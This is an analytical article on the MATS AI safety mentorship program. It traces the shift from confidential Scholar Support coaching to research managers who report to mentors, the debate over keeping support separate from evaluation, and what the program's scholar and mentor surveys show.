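# Scholar Support at MATS and the origin of the research manager role

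## How Scholar Support worked

Scholar Support offered one-to-one coaching to participants in MATS, a research mentorship program in Berkeley, California. The participants were learning to do AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and the coaching added to the supervision they got from senior researchers. The coaches helped with planning, productivity, careers and communication, and did not pass on what they heard to the supervisors. From the winter of 2023-24, MATS mostly replaced the service with research managers, who check in with participants every week and do report to supervisors.

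### The program around it

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) was formerly called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran it with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It aims to increase the number of people who can do useful safety research, whether at an existing organisation, at a new one they found, or independently. Early-career researchers, formerly called scholars and now called fellows, spend a fixed term on a project under a mentor, a senior researcher with their own research agenda. The scholars under one mentor form a "stream", and people apply to particular streams. Getting in was hard, and one mentor in 2023 wanted applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

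*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) describes how that summer's cohort moved through the program, using MATS's own figures. Of 461 applicants, 69 entered a remote Training Phase in June, with a course on alignment and reading lists from their mentors. Sixty went on to the Research Phase, which ran from July 10 to September 1 under 15 mentors. Fifty of these scholars worked in an office in Berkeley and ten worked remotely. The Extension Phase then offered about four more months of supported research. Of the 33 scholars who applied for it, 25 got in, based mainly on their mentor's endorsement, the grade on a written research plan, and whether they had found outside funding.

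In its call for applications, MATS (2023) told scholars to expect one to two hours a week with their mentors during the Research Phase, plus messages on Slack, out of a 40-hour week. Scholars could get stuck between meetings, and in the same call MATS encouraged them to "make full use" of Scholar Support, which it described as check-ins, research coaching, debugging and "general executive help".

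The service was only a few months old at that point. According to MATS's *winter 2023* page, it began with the previous cohort, in the winter of 2022-23, when the program had 58 scholars and 17 mentors. MATS seems to have originally planned a slightly different form of support. Its call for applications for that cohort promised help from "Technical Generalist staff" who would act as teaching assistants and perhaps assist with mentoring. The support scholars received included dedicated staff who met with them regularly one-to-one to discuss research strategy and getting unstuck. MATS described the staff that way in April 2023, in a reply to *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, whose author wanted the program to teach more philosophy of science. By then MATS considered scholar support one of its three main ways of developing researchers, along with mentorship and the curriculum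 of seminars and workshops.

### What a Specialist did

In summer 2023 the team had five coaches for the 60 scholars. Meetings were optional, and scholars booked them as they wanted. In June, shortly before the Research Phase began, MATS (2023) advertised for one to three of these coaches, under the title "Scholar Support Specialist", at $35 to $60 an hour depending on experience and location. The job was for an estimated 20 to 40 hours a week over three months, from late June to early September, and could be extended. Specialists would normally work from Berkeley and report to a Scholar Support Lead, who met with them regularly one-to-one.

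Most of the listed duties involve talking with scholars one at a time. MATS wanted Specialists to help scholars set goals and overcome obstacles, give them advice, and check in regularly by text, by phone or in person. Specialists would also help scholars prepare for meetings with their mentors, point them to other resources, and run workshops on speeding up research. MATS held nine workshops that summer, on topics including grant applications and career planning, and the support staff also offered open office hours where scholars could work on their writing and presentations.

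When hiring Specialists, MATS asked for people who could solve abstract problems, were introspective, and were good at modelling other people's minds. Knowledge of machine learning or alignment was a bonus, as was teaching experience. Specialists did need some familiarity with worries particular to the field, such as "doomerism" (despair about the prospects of surviving AI) and "infohazards" (true information that does harm if it spreads).

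MATS also required Specialists to understand confidentiality and to keep it "where predefined boundaries exist". A Specialist could take a scholar's question or concern to the MATS executive team only with that scholar's permission. Specialists were also supposed to notice patterns across the cohort, such as a point in the program when many scholars came under stress, and raise these with their own team or with management. They did not pass scholars' confidences on to mentors, since scholars might hide their problems from people who were evaluating them.

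### The techniques

MATS named four techniques in the advertisement, and a newcomer would probably not guess what any of them involves.

*Pair debugging* is an exercise from the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. One person explores a "bug", which can be any problem in their work or life, not just in code, and a second person helps them understand it. The helper's main temptation is to solve the problem for them. In the discussion of *Pair Debug to Understand, not Fix*, one person who had learned the exercise at the Center reported that offering a ready solution rarely worked, because it was often wrong in some way and the conversation then stalled. They had more success with leading questions, because the other person would find the solution themselves, or sometimes a better one.

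*Backchaining* means planning backward from the result you want. You ask what would have to be in place just before it, then repeat the question for each answer until you reach something you can do today. The usual alternative is to start from whatever is in front of you and hope it leads somewhere.

In *builder/breaker*, one side makes a proposal and the other tries to break it. The builder then repairs the proposal or drops it. Alignment researchers know the method from a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, which presents its reasoning as an imaginary dialogue between the two roles. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski (2022) accepts that the method can be a contest with a winner but finds it more fruitful as a cooperative game, since two safety researchers want the same thing. A coach surely needs the cooperative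 version.

*Crux decomposition*, which also had its own workshop that summer, breaks a big disagreement or decision into smaller questions. A crux is a question whose answer would change your mind about the big one. A scholar torn between two projects may have ten considerations, but only one or two that could change the choice, and those are the ones worth a day of investigation.

Suppose a scholar meets with the coach four weeks into the Research Phase. She is testing whether language models that sound confident are right more often, and she has spent nine days writing test questions. She has 400 and wants 5,000. She sees her mentor on Thursday, and her research plan is due on Friday. She tells the coach that she needs to work longer hours.

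The coach starts with backchaining and asks the scholar what she wants to have on the last day of the program. She wants a ten-minute talk with one solid result. For that she needs a graph that compares two models, and for the graph she needs each model's answers to a reasonable number of questions. The coach asks how many is reasonable and learns that the scholar picked 5,000 because a paper she admires used that many.

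Now they switch to builder/breaker. She proposes to stop writing questions and run the 400 she has through both models before Thursday. The coach tries to break the plan by asking whether any difference between the models could be just noise. She calculates that with 400 questions, the standard error on a model's accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points, so she could detect a ten-point gap between the models but not a two-point one. The coach then asks whether the questions have anything in common that could mislead her. Nearly all of them are about geography, so she decides to replace a hundred with questions on other subjects, which will take an afternoon.

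She leaves with a three-day plan and one question to ask her mentor, which is whether a gap of less than ten points would be interesting enough to pursue. The coach has not tried to answer it, because it requires knowledge of the field and is a good use of the mentor's time.

### Mentors, coaches and the Community Manager

Mentors were responsible for the research itself, including what to work on, whether an idea was sound, and what to try next. Rocket and colleagues report a survey in which about half the scholars said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of a project, while the other half had mentors who engaged more with the implementation. About a quarter had total creative control over their research direction, and another quarter picked a project from a list or had one assigned.

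Coaches helped scholars with productivity, career decisions and communication with mentors and collaborators. They also helped scholars scope a project, choose between directions and finish the work. These last tasks overlapped with mentoring, but a coach would help a scholar reach a decision about a project, whereas a mentor could say from experience that the project was a bad one. In May 2023, MATS described the service as a supplement to mentorship that would solve scholars' problems and so leave them more time for research.

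The Scholar Support team did not explicitly cover technical help, and mentors covered it only sometimes, so a scholar whose code would not run, or who could not work out a new software library, had no obvious person to ask. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest office hours for future cohorts, or a better way for scholars to help each other.

A third person, the Community Manager, handled emotional support. MATS advertised this job alongside the Specialist's, at $30 to $55 an hour, but as a full-time position for the second half of 2023, preferably continuing afterwards. The Community Manager reported to the Director of Program. Scholars could go to the Community Manager about conflicts with other scholars or their mentor, about their mental health, or for a referral to a doctor. The job also involved organising talks and social events, and MATS wanted someone who could function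 in a crisis, such as an assault. A previous Community Manager had drafted the program's community health policy and collected resources for scholars seeking an ADHD diagnosis.

The coach and the Community Manager were each the first source of help for different problems, but the line between them cannot have been very sharp. A scholar who came in to talk about procrastination might turn out to be anxious or miserable, and one who had quarreled with a mentor could reasonably have gone to either. MATS made the Community Manager the primary support for emotionally heavy conversations but told prospective Specialists to expect some too. Rocket and colleagues include mental health among the problems that Scholar Support helped to resolve.

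### Who used it

Of the 60 scholars in the Research Phase, 49 booked at least one meeting with Scholar Support, and 35 booked more than one. The 197 meetings took 160 hours in total, an average of just under 50 minutes each.

Scholars who used the service spent an average of 3.4 hours in meetings over the summer, but ten of them took half of all the hours, or about eight hours each. That is roughly an hour a week for the whole phase. The other 39 averaged about two hours. Scholar Support was therefore regular weekly coaching for perhaps a sixth of the cohort, while most of the rest went a few times when they had a problem. Use of the Community Manager was also uneven, with around 15% of scholars accounting for most of those meetings and around half of all scholars going just once.

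Spread over five coaches and eight weeks, the 160 hours of meetings come to only four hours per coach per week, whereas MATS had advertised for 20 to 40 hours of work a week. Preparation, workshops, office hours, team meetings and text check-ins must account for some of the gap, and some coaches may not have worked the advertised hours. Still, the amount of time scholars chose to book seems low compared with the time MATS was prepared to pay for.

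Of the 49 users, 28 wrote comments on what had been particularly helpful about the meetings. Career planning and advice came up most often (28%, or about eight people), followed by task prioritization (25%, about seven) and general problem solving (14%, about four). About three people each mentioned accountability and tools for modelling their own procrastination. Several other benefits got about two mentions each, including better communication with mentors and peers, and "rubberducking", a programmers' term for explaining a problem aloud to a listener who barely needs to reply.

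The ranking is tentative, since two or three more comments could have changed the order and the 21 users who wrote nothing may have felt differently. The list is fairly ordinary: scholars who commented remembered help with deciding what to do next, either that week or after the program ended. None of them mentioned backchaining, builder/breaker or crux decomposition by name, though a coach may well have used these techniques to help someone prioritize.

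## Confidential coaching or reports to mentors

MATS kept its coaches and mentors apart on purpose, and then largely changed its mind.

### Why have separate coaches?

Rocket and colleagues give three reasons for Scholar Support, and only one of them requires confidentiality.

One reason is that mentors were short of time. They had an hour or two a week with a scholar and often covered only the technical side of the research, and a coach could deal with the rest. Mentors may have even less time now. According to a later essay, *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, the default is one 30-minute meeting a week that covers only the research.

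Mentors also lacked some of the skills that scholars needed. An excellent interpretability researcher may have no useful advice on procrastination or whether to do a PhD, but MATS could hire coaches who were able to help with these.

The remaining reason is that mentors evaluated scholars for MATS, and possibly for grantmakers too, so a scholar who had wasted two weeks on a bad plan had a motive to hide it from the person best placed to help. MATS called its solution "air-gapping", a computer security term for keeping a machine disconnected from any network.

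The case for confidentiality depends on the argument about incentives, because the arguments about time and skill would apply equally to a coach who told the mentor everything.

### The air-gapping argument

*Air-gapping evaluation and support* (Kidd, 2022) made that case in general terms in December 2022, some months before the summer program. Ryan Kidd had a management role at MATS and later co-wrote its retrospectives.

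His argument starts from a conflict between two jobs. Evaluators, such as examiners, job interviewers and peer reviewers, try to find flaws, and do this best when they are somewhat adversarial. Supporters, such as counsellors and lawyers, try to help people overcome their flaws. Both do better when they know more about a person, but the person may have good reason to confide only in the supporter.

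One of Kidd's examples is someone with a secret drug problem, which an employer might be right to count against them. If the person suspects that a psychologist will tell the employer, the safest thing is to avoid the psychologist, so the employer learns nothing and the person gets no help.

Kidd thinks an employer's promise not to punish people for being honest is hard to enforce convincingly. He sees a similar weakness in antidiscrimination law. The law can require an interviewer to ignore a disability, but the interviewer may still be biased, either unconsciously or because the disability might affect the work. A candidate who knows this may not disclose the disability. With an air gap, the candidate doesn't have to trust the evaluator to be fair, because the evaluator never gets the information.

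Kidd thinks evaluators benefit too. They want candidates to get help and improve, but they may lack the resources or experience to provide it. They may also worry that making an exception for one person will compromise their judgment of the others. An independent supporter relieves them of both problems.

He concludes that evaluation and support should be "somewhat" air-gapped, except for information that might prevent harm to other people. He also accepts that anyone who wants both to filter out weak candidates and to help promising ones has to balance the two.

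### Objections and replies

The commenter calebp doubted that evaluation was so adversarial in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has close ties to AI safety. Calebp had heard of many people in the movement who were very open with hiring managers and funders, because they wanted the manager to make a good decision or to find out whether their own project was worth doing. If most scholars are like that, an air gap protects very little.

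Linda Linsefors replied that she used to be open with everyone but had stopped. She said she couldn't tell an evaluator everything relevant, and that when she applied for funding she never got a chance to clear up misconceptions. She would now keep quiet about a personal issue that might look like an obstacle but, for complicated reasons, wasn't one.

I think her argument is better than Kidd's because it works even if nobody is adversarial. Even when an applicant and a funder want the same thing, the applicant may do better to say nothing, because telling only part of a complicated story can mislead the funder more than leaving it out.

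Kidd agreed with calebp that effective altruists were much better about disclosure than private industry, but he saw room for more support that was separate from evaluation. When calebp asked for examples of cases where the two weren't separate enough, Kidd had none to share yet. Rocket and colleagues later cited observations of earlier cohorts and conversations with scholars, but didn't describe a particular case. The claim that scholars hide problems from mentors is plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin.

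Kidd had cited the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism as an example of the confidential support he wanted more of. Linsefors also objected to this example, pointing out that the team wasn't air-gapped.

Another commenter, Linch, said managers normally do both jobs. Kidd replied that he had to balance them himself, and that a human resources department should exist even where management is fair. D0TheMath thought most such departments were probably useless at support and urged MATS to design something better from first principles. Kidd explained he had only meant a person who puts support ahead of evaluation.

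NunoSempere distinguished between evaluations that people seek in order to improve and evaluations by an outside party, such as a job interview. Kidd counted the first kind as support. Mentors give both kinds, often in the same meeting. A scholar needs blunt criticism of a half-finished idea, and the person giving it will also be asked for an endorsement.

A year later, in the discussion of the summer retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, one commenter suggested an interim compromise in which mentors would get anonymised information about which problems scholars had and how often. If a certain percentage of scholars were depressed, for instance, mentors should probably know. Ideally, the commenter thought, evaluators would deserve to be trusted with scholars' weaknesses and scholars would know it, but the commenter wasn't sure how to bring that about.

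This would have been easy to try, since Specialists were already supposed to look for patterns across the cohort. But the numbers would have to cover the whole cohort, because mentors had only four scholars each on average that summer, and a mentor who heard that one of the four was depressed could probably guess which one. A figure for all 60 scholars would be safer, but a mentor couldn't learn from it that a particular project was stuck.

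### What confidentiality cost

Rocket and colleagues defend the air gap in their retrospective but also announce its partial removal. The Scholar Support team had come to find it plausible that strict confidentiality toward mentors "leaves too much value on the table". Mentors would benefit from knowing how their scholars were doing, and scholars from having support staff who understood what the mentors wanted, especially since mentors' research directions could change during the program. A coach unaware of such a change might help a scholar plan work that the mentor no longer cared about.

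Much of what a coach hears isn't embarrassing. For example, experiments are running late, the scholar is waiting for access to computing power, or two collaborators have different ideas of what they are building. A strict confidentiality rule keeps all of this from the mentor, along with the secrets.

The booking system also let two scholars with the same mentor meet with different coaches, which made it hard to identify common themes (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2024, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). The coaches typically did not meet with mentors either.

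Suppose three scholars in a stream keep leaving their group meeting unsure what they have agreed to do. One tells her coach, who suggests taking better notes. Another tells a different coach, who thinks the scholar lacks confidence and works on that. The third doesn't book a meeting. Both coaches responded sensibly, but nobody has realised that the mentor should end the meeting with a list of tasks.

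### The pilot with Ethan Perez

MATS tried an alternative during the Extension Phase in autumn 2023. It worked with one mentor, Ethan Perez, who had joined the program that summer. The MATS Program Coordinator in London took on the role of research manager and held a mandatory check-in every week with each of Perez's scholars. Scholar Support had emphasised matters around the research, such as time management and accountability, but these check-ins were about the research itself. The scholars answered four questions:

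- How is the project going?
- What are the main bottlenecks?
- Has anything changed in how much computing power you use or need?
- Do you have any feedback for Ethan this week?

The research manager condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez. One person now worked with both the mentor and every scholar in the stream, so a problem that three scholars shared would come up three times in the same notes.

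The question about feedback also lets scholars give feedback to their mentor indirectly. A scholar who wouldn't tell Perez that his comments were confusing could tell the research manager. In a small stream, though, Perez might well have guessed who had said it.

Perez was delighted and said the notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" with scholars and raised considerations he wished he had known about earlier. utilistrutil and colleagues report that the pilot exceeded MATS's expectations and that MATS therefore decided to offer primarily Research Management from then on.

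This was not much evidence for such a large change. The pilot involved a single mentor, and the praise MATS quoted came from the person who received the reports, not from the scholars they were about. It also ran during the Extension Phase, when scholars see less of their mentors and a written update is probably more useful. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* supports this last point. It reports that in the next cohort, research management helped more during the extension than during the main program, in large part because mentors were less engaged and scholars had to be more independent.

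MATS had other arguments for research managers. Some mentors worked remotely, and a research manager could support their scholars in person and tell the mentors things they would otherwise miss. Research managers also reduced the time mentors spent on each scholar, so a mentor might be able to take more scholars if MATS had the money for them. Confidential coaches could save mentors time too, but they couldn't tell a remote mentor what was happening in Berkeley.

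The new service began with the winter cohort, whose Research Phase ran from January 8 to March 15, 2024. Some mentors in that cohort still had no research manager. For the extension that followed, MATS expanded the London team to two full-time staff, who offered research management to every scholar by default and worked more closely with mentors than before.

### What was left of the air gap

Rocket and colleagues had planned for staff to summarise research blockers, project directions and other trends for mentors "with scholar consent". The staff member who wrote the reports for Perez later recalled having scholars edit them before they went out. Scholars could presumably correct mistakes or remove anything they had meant only for the research manager.

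The Community Manager also stayed separate from evaluation, at least "when appropriate". utilistrutil and colleagues still argue that scholars need to be able to seek help with their mental health or a conflict without fearing the consequences. MATS still accepted Kidd's argument for these problems, but had decided that research problems were different.

However, consent protects scholars less than a strict rule does. A scholar can refuse, but a mentor who gets updates on three out of four scholars will wonder about the fourth. Editing the report has a similar limit. If a scholar is a week behind because she has been sleeping badly, she can take out the part about sleep, but then the mentor may assume that she is slow or lazy. This is Linsefors's problem again, since it is hard to explain something complicated in a short weekly report.

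The old rule was also simpler for scholars, who could tell a coach anything about their work without wondering whether it would reach their mentor. After the change, they had to rely on the research manager's discretion, or ask.

It's hard to tell how much less candid this made scholars, because people who hold back don't usually say so. Some winter scholars clearly trusted their research managers. One said that the main benefit was "having someone I can safely talk with about various dilemmas and confusions". Another was grateful for emotional support, especially on behalf of a struggling colleague in the same stream.

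### Should scholars write their own reports?

One reader of MATS's account of the change hadn't expected research management to be more helpful than Scholar Support. The reader wondered whether research managers should gradually shift from writing reports for mentors to helping scholars write their own. Scholars would then learn to "manage up", or handle the relationship with their supervisor, which the reader considered one of the most important soft skills for success in research.

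A MATS staff member agreed that the skill was very important and said it was one of the main things MATS taught its research managers. But scholars had only ten weeks to complete a research project, so teaching it to them would take time from something else. MATS offered technical mentoring that scholars would struggle to find elsewhere, whereas they could in theory learn soft skills anywhere. The staff member therefore leaned slightly against spending much time on it in the main phase. A workshop toward the end might work, as might teaching it during the four-month extension, when scholars were becoming more independent anyway.

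The staff member who had reported to Perez answered more practically, saying that research managers already spent a fair amount of time helping people prepare for meetings with their supervisors. Scholars who edited their own reports also got some practice.

The argument about time is reasonable, though I'm not sure how much time is involved. A scholar already has to answer the four questions aloud, and writing the answers down might take another twenty minutes. The reader's proposal would also have restored some of the lost confidentiality, because a scholar who writes the report decides what goes into it. But mentors would then lose an independent view of the project, which some of them valued a great deal.

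### Where the two models part

The most visible difference is who starts the contact. With Scholar Support, scholars had to notice that they had a problem and decide that it deserved someone's time, and some never booked a meeting. The staff member who had worked with Perez thought research management was more valuable because research managers proactively contacted every scholar in a stream.

utilistrutil and colleagues add that when everyone gets a research manager by default, nobody has to weigh the "reputational consequences" of requesting support. They back this up by quoting the old passage about scholars who hide problems from their mentors. I think the passage only half fits. A standing appointment makes it less awkward to ask for help, but it doesn't make it any safer to admit to something that might end up in a report. Nor does an appointment guarantee that scholars know what to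 do with it. In the spring 2024 extension, some junior scholars were unsure how to get the most out of a research manager, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*.

The models also differ in who sees the information. One winter mentor liked getting updates from someone else as a check on anything the scholar "doesn't say directly to me, but that I should know". The air gap had existed to prevent this. Another mentor described hearing about small problems and dissatisfaction in time to deal with them at the next meeting, rather than much later or not at all. This benefits a scholar whose mentor responds by helping. But admission to the Extension Phase still depended partly on the mentor's endorsement, so anything in a report could affect that decision, even if the research manager had no say in it.

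A Specialist worked for the scholar, while a research manager works for both the scholar and the mentor. This usually causes no trouble, because the scholar and mentor both want the project to succeed. For example, one mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on the scholars' feedback, which presumably helped everyone. The difficult case is a scholar who is doing badly but might recover with a few weeks of help. The scholar would like that time before the mentor finds out, but the mentor would want to know now. A Specialist could help without telling the mentor, whereas a research manager has to decide how much to disclose in that week's report.

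## What the surveys show

At the end of both programs, MATS asked scholars what the one-to-one support had been worth to them. The questions were much the same, which allows a rough comparison of Scholar Support with research management. Scholars rated the two about equally, while mentors reported large benefits from research management.

### The main figures

In summer 2023, MATS put the questions to scholars who said they had attended at least one Scholar Support session. Rocket and colleagues report a total of 658 productive hours gained and an average of 22, which implies that about 30 of the 49 users answered. In the winter, 56 of 63 scholars completed the final survey. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that all 56 put a value on research management, though about four of them had never met with a research manager. The same calculation suggests that about 15 mentors answered.

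The questions were:

- **Recommendation.** From 1 to 10, how likely would you be to recommend the service to future scholars? The Net Promoter Score (NPS) is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below.
- **Grant-equivalent value.** If you had got a grant instead of the meetings, "how much would you have needed to receive in order to be indifferent"? In the winter, MATS added that scholars should answer with hindsight and count all their meetings together.
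- **Productive hours.** How many more productive hours did you have because of the meetings? The period was the last 8 weeks in the summer and the last 10 in the winter.
- **Amount accomplished (winter only).** By what percentage did research management change how much you got done?

| | Scholar Support, summer 2023 (scholars) | Research Management, winter 2023-24 (scholars) | Research Management, winter 2023-24 (mentors) |
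|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | about 30 (inferred) | 56 | about 15 (inferred) |
| Likelihood to recommend, mean | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| NPS | 28 | 23 | 7 |
| Grant-equivalent value, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Grant-equivalent value, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Productive hours gained, mean | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| More accomplished, mean | – | 14% | 12% |
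| More accomplished, median | – | 10% | 10% |

The difference in NPS between the two groups of scholars means very little. With 30 respondents, one person who answers 9 instead of 8 raises the score by more than three points, so two people could account for the whole gap.

Both services did well by these scholars' standards. The summer cohort gave their own mentors an average of 8.0 and an NPS of 29, almost the same as they gave the coaches, and gave the introductory alignment course 6.8 and −18. But a high rating doesn't mean a service mattered much. The median winter scholar rated both mentorship and research management 8 out of 10, yet called mentorship a "significant" portion of the program's value and research management a "small" one. One scholar who chose "small" still found research management surprisingly useful and wished they had had a research manager during their PhD.

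### The $40,000 answer

The average grant value was more than twice as high in the summer, but the median was lower. The average was higher partly because one scholar answered $40,000. The scholar confirmed that this wasn't a typo and cited help with prioritization, career decisions and choosing a project, among other things.

If 30 people answered, their valuations add up to about $111,000, and this one scholar's $40,000 answer makes up 36% of that. Without it, the average falls from $3,705 to about $2,450. Even if all 49 users had answered, removing it would bring the average below $3,000.

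The winter average needs a smaller, upward correction because it seems to include the four or so scholars who never met with a research manager. If they all answered zero, the average among the others was about $1,850. The summer average is then roughly $600 higher than the winter average, while the summer median is $250 lower.

This pattern would make sense if Scholar Support had been worth a lot to a few people. The median summer answer was $750, so the lower half of the answers can't add up to much more than $11,000, and the upper half must have averaged over $4,000 even without the $40,000 answer. In the winter, the upper half averaged at most about $3,400. The ten heaviest users of the coaching may well have given most of the high answers. The groups are small, though, so a few different people could have changed the result.

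### Hours gained

The median scholar in both programs reported gaining one productive hour a week, after adjusting for program length. The average was about 2.8 hours a week in the summer program and 2.1 in the winter.

The summer's coaching meetings took 160 hours in total, so scholars reported gaining about four productive hours per hour of meetings. This assumes that users who didn't answer the survey gained nothing. If they gained as much as those who answered, the figure is about six and a half. It is unclear whether scholars subtracted the time they spent in the meetings from the gains they reported.

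MATS gives no matching total of meeting hours for the winter. Weekly check-ins of 30 to 60 minutes would add up to 5 to 10 hours per scholar over the term, for an average gain of 21 productive hours, or two to four per hour of meetings. That is probably a lower return than in the summer, which is unsurprising because research managers also met with people who were doing fine. One experienced researcher working alone said most of the meetings weren't a great use of time.

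It may be fairer to compare the two across the whole cohort, including scholars who never used the service. Scholar Support added between 1.4 and 2.2 hours per scholar per week, depending on how the users who didn't answer are counted, and research management added about two. Research management helped less per meeting but made up for it by reaching nearly everyone, and neither clearly did better overall.

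MATS describes the questions about hours and about the amount accomplished as "functionally similar", but the winter answers to them differ. The 21 hours are only about 5% of a ten-week term at 40 hours a week, while scholars said they had accomplished 14% more. This may be partly because few people are productive for 40 hours a week, and partly because good advice can save a scholar from spending three weeks on the wrong experiment, which gets more done without adding any hours. Or perhaps people are just bad at answering one or both questions.

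### What mentors got out of it

The roughly 15 mentors valued research management at $88,000 in total, and the 56 scholars valued it at $95,810. If both groups' answers are right, nearly half of its value went to the mentors, whom the confidential coaches typically never met. This is the best evidence in the surveys for the change of model.

Mentors didn't report large savings of time, though. They gained fewer hours than scholars but valued each hour much more highly. Among those who gained any hours, MATS calculates that the average mentor valued an hour at $690 and the average scholar at $160. MATS suggests that mentors may have better-paid jobs or value their productivity more. Even the scholars' figure is more than five times their stipend of $30 an hour, so respondents were either including benefits other than time or overestimating the value of their time.

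MATS also asked mentors to rate the support they got. A 5 meant that time with the research manager was about as valuable as whatever they would otherwise have done with it, and a 10 meant it was at least ten times as valuable. The average rating was 7.3. Every mentor who answered wanted to continue with a research manager, and all but one wanted the same person.

Some mentors reported that their meetings with scholars had improved a lot, others only modestly. One mentor in the second group said the research manager had helped them gauge how their scholar felt about the project's direction, but guessed that they "probably would have settled on the same direction" anyway, though more slowly.

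### Could mentors have given the same help?

In the summer, MATS asked scholars how much of Scholar Support's value their mentor could have provided with enough time. Thirty-five percent said little or none, 50% said some, and 15% said nearly all. When MATS asked whether their mentor would have given them more time if asked, 55% said "probably not" or "definitely not".

Rocket and colleagues take this as support for their arguments about mentors' time and skills, but the support is only moderate. About two-thirds of respondents thought their mentor could have supplied at least some of the value, and 45%, who may never have asked for the extra time, didn't rule out getting it.

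A mentor could replace a coach only by being both able and willing, so the two answers are more informative together. In the winter, MATS asked scholars to assume that their mentor would spend as much extra time with them as the research manager had, and then looked at both answers together. Seven percent of scholars, or about four people, thought their mentor probably or certainly would have provided better support than their research manager did.

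Mentors answered the same pair of questions, and all of them said they could have provided some of the value. Fifty-seven percent said they would "probably not" have spent the time, 36% said "probably yes" and 7% said "almost certainly yes". These percentages fit 14 mentors, split eight, five and one, so six thought they would have done at least part of the job themselves.

If a mentor with three scholars took over a half-hour weekly check-in with each, they would spend 15 hours on it over the term, and MATS points out that this time might be better spent on the mentor's own research. A research manager can therefore be worth having even if the mentor would do the job equally well.

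The questions also leave out the help scholars could get from each other. In 2024, MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programs, and 82% called their peers either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Peers can listen to someone think aloud, or ask whether they have started a task they were putting off. Without coaches or research managers, scholars would presumably have turned to each other more and still gotten some of the reported benefit.

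### Where the questions came from

Rocket and colleagues credit the questions about grants and productive hours to Lynette Bye, who has coached effective altruists since 2017. They cite her 2020 review of her business, Effective Altruism Coaching, though their grant question is worded more like the one in her 2019 report. Bye's results are useful because she checked the answers in ways that MATS didn't.

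Her clients valued four sessions at an average of $6,857 in 2020, up from $1,522 the year before, but the median rose only from $800 to $1,000. At least one of the 59 respondents answered $100,000, which skewed the average, a problem MATS also had.

Bye also asked clients how much they would have paid for the sessions out of their own pockets. The average was $774, about a ninth of the grant value. Only 22 people answered this question, so the two groups aren't the same, but some gap would be expected anyway because people generally demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. MATS reports only the grant value.

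Whether Scholar Support appears to have been worth its cost could depend on the choice of survey question. If MATS employed five coaches for eight weeks at the hours and pay it had advertised, it spent between $28,000 and $96,000 on wages. The summer valuations total about $111,000, which is more than that. But if they were nine times too high, the service was worth about $12,000 to its users, less than MATS spent. Neither valuation includes any benefit to AI safety, which was the reason for offering the service, and students may be unable to pay much for something that helps them a lot.

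Bye's results on hours were more reassuring. Clients estimated that coaching gave them 25 extra productive hours a month. She also asked for their total productive hours before and after coaching, and for the 24 who answered both times, the average increase was 28 hours. The similar figures suggest that people don't just make up a flattering number when asked how much coaching helped, although both rely on memory. Only two clients had tracked their time both before and after.

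### Reasons for doubt

In her 2019 report, Bye warned that clients might feel social pressure to tell her she had helped, or want to believe they had spent their time well. She thought the real gain was probably smaller than the reported one. The same caution applies at MATS, where scholars were describing staff they had seen for weeks. MATS evidently knew who had written at least some of the answers, since it confirmed the $40,000 answer with its author.

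Bye also worried about regression to the mean. People tend to look for a coach when their work is going worse than normal, and a bad month is usually followed by a better one even without coaching. This probably inflated the summer figures more than the winter ones, because most winter scholars got a research manager whether or not they were stuck.

Most users of Scholar Support chose to spend time on another meeting, which suggests that they found the first one useful. Because the service was optional, their return is stronger evidence than attendance at a standing weekly appointment would be.

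The cohorts also differed in other ways that could have changed how much help scholars needed. The winter program was two weeks longer, had a different office and mostly new mentors, and had replaced the introductory course with weekly discussions. MATS also designed the surveys itself and published the results in documents that asked for donations. One reader of the summer retrospective felt that MATS was trying to "oversell" the mentors' ratings of scholars in its summary and would have preferred plain averages. However, MATS did publish low scores and critical comments.

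MATS has some measures that don't depend on scholars' opinions of their own progress. Halfway through each program, graders who were mostly or entirely alumni marked the scholars' research plans. The average was 74 out of 100 in the summer, and the median was 76 in the winter. Final talks averaged 86 both times. Mentors' enthusiasm for their scholars' continued research averaged 8.1 out of 10 in both programs.

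These results show no sign of a large difference between the two models, but there could easily be a moderate one that they don't show. Mentors' ratings in particular seem to vary little. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of later cohorts, reports an average of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in each of four programs. Mentors also tended to rate a scholar similarly on every quality, as if they were basing each rating on a single overall impression.

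### A better test

The surveys lack a comparison group of similar scholars who had no coaching. When a reader suggested a randomised trial to Bye, she replied that she had no easy control group because she took on every client she thought she could help. MATS has had a better opportunity to make this comparison, since it decides which streams get a research manager and when.

MATS could, for example, give half the streams a research manager from the first week and the other half from the sixth. In between, graders who don't know which streams have a manager would mark the research plans. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy 2025* (2025) describes a similar waitlist design that the British government used to test a course for civil servants. With about 20 mentors in a cohort, MATS would probably need to combine several cohorts to detect an effect of 10%. Some mentors would also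 object to waiting.

A cheaper approach is to follow applicants who were narrowly rejected. Mathematica's *The NIH Undergraduate Scholarship Program* compares young biomedical researchers who won a scholarship with finalists who didn't. At MATS, this approach would measure the effect of the whole program, but it couldn't separate the effect of research management from that of mentorship, housing or the company of other scholars.

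No controlled trial of coaching for AI safety researchers seems to exist. MATS also doesn't seem to have published an equally detailed survey of research management in the main phase of any program after winter 2023-24.

### Is a research manager worth one more scholar?

A single later figure comes from a recruitment post in which MATS staff describe their jobs. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, writes that scholars estimate research management helps them get 18% more done on average. He doesn't give the median or the number of respondents.

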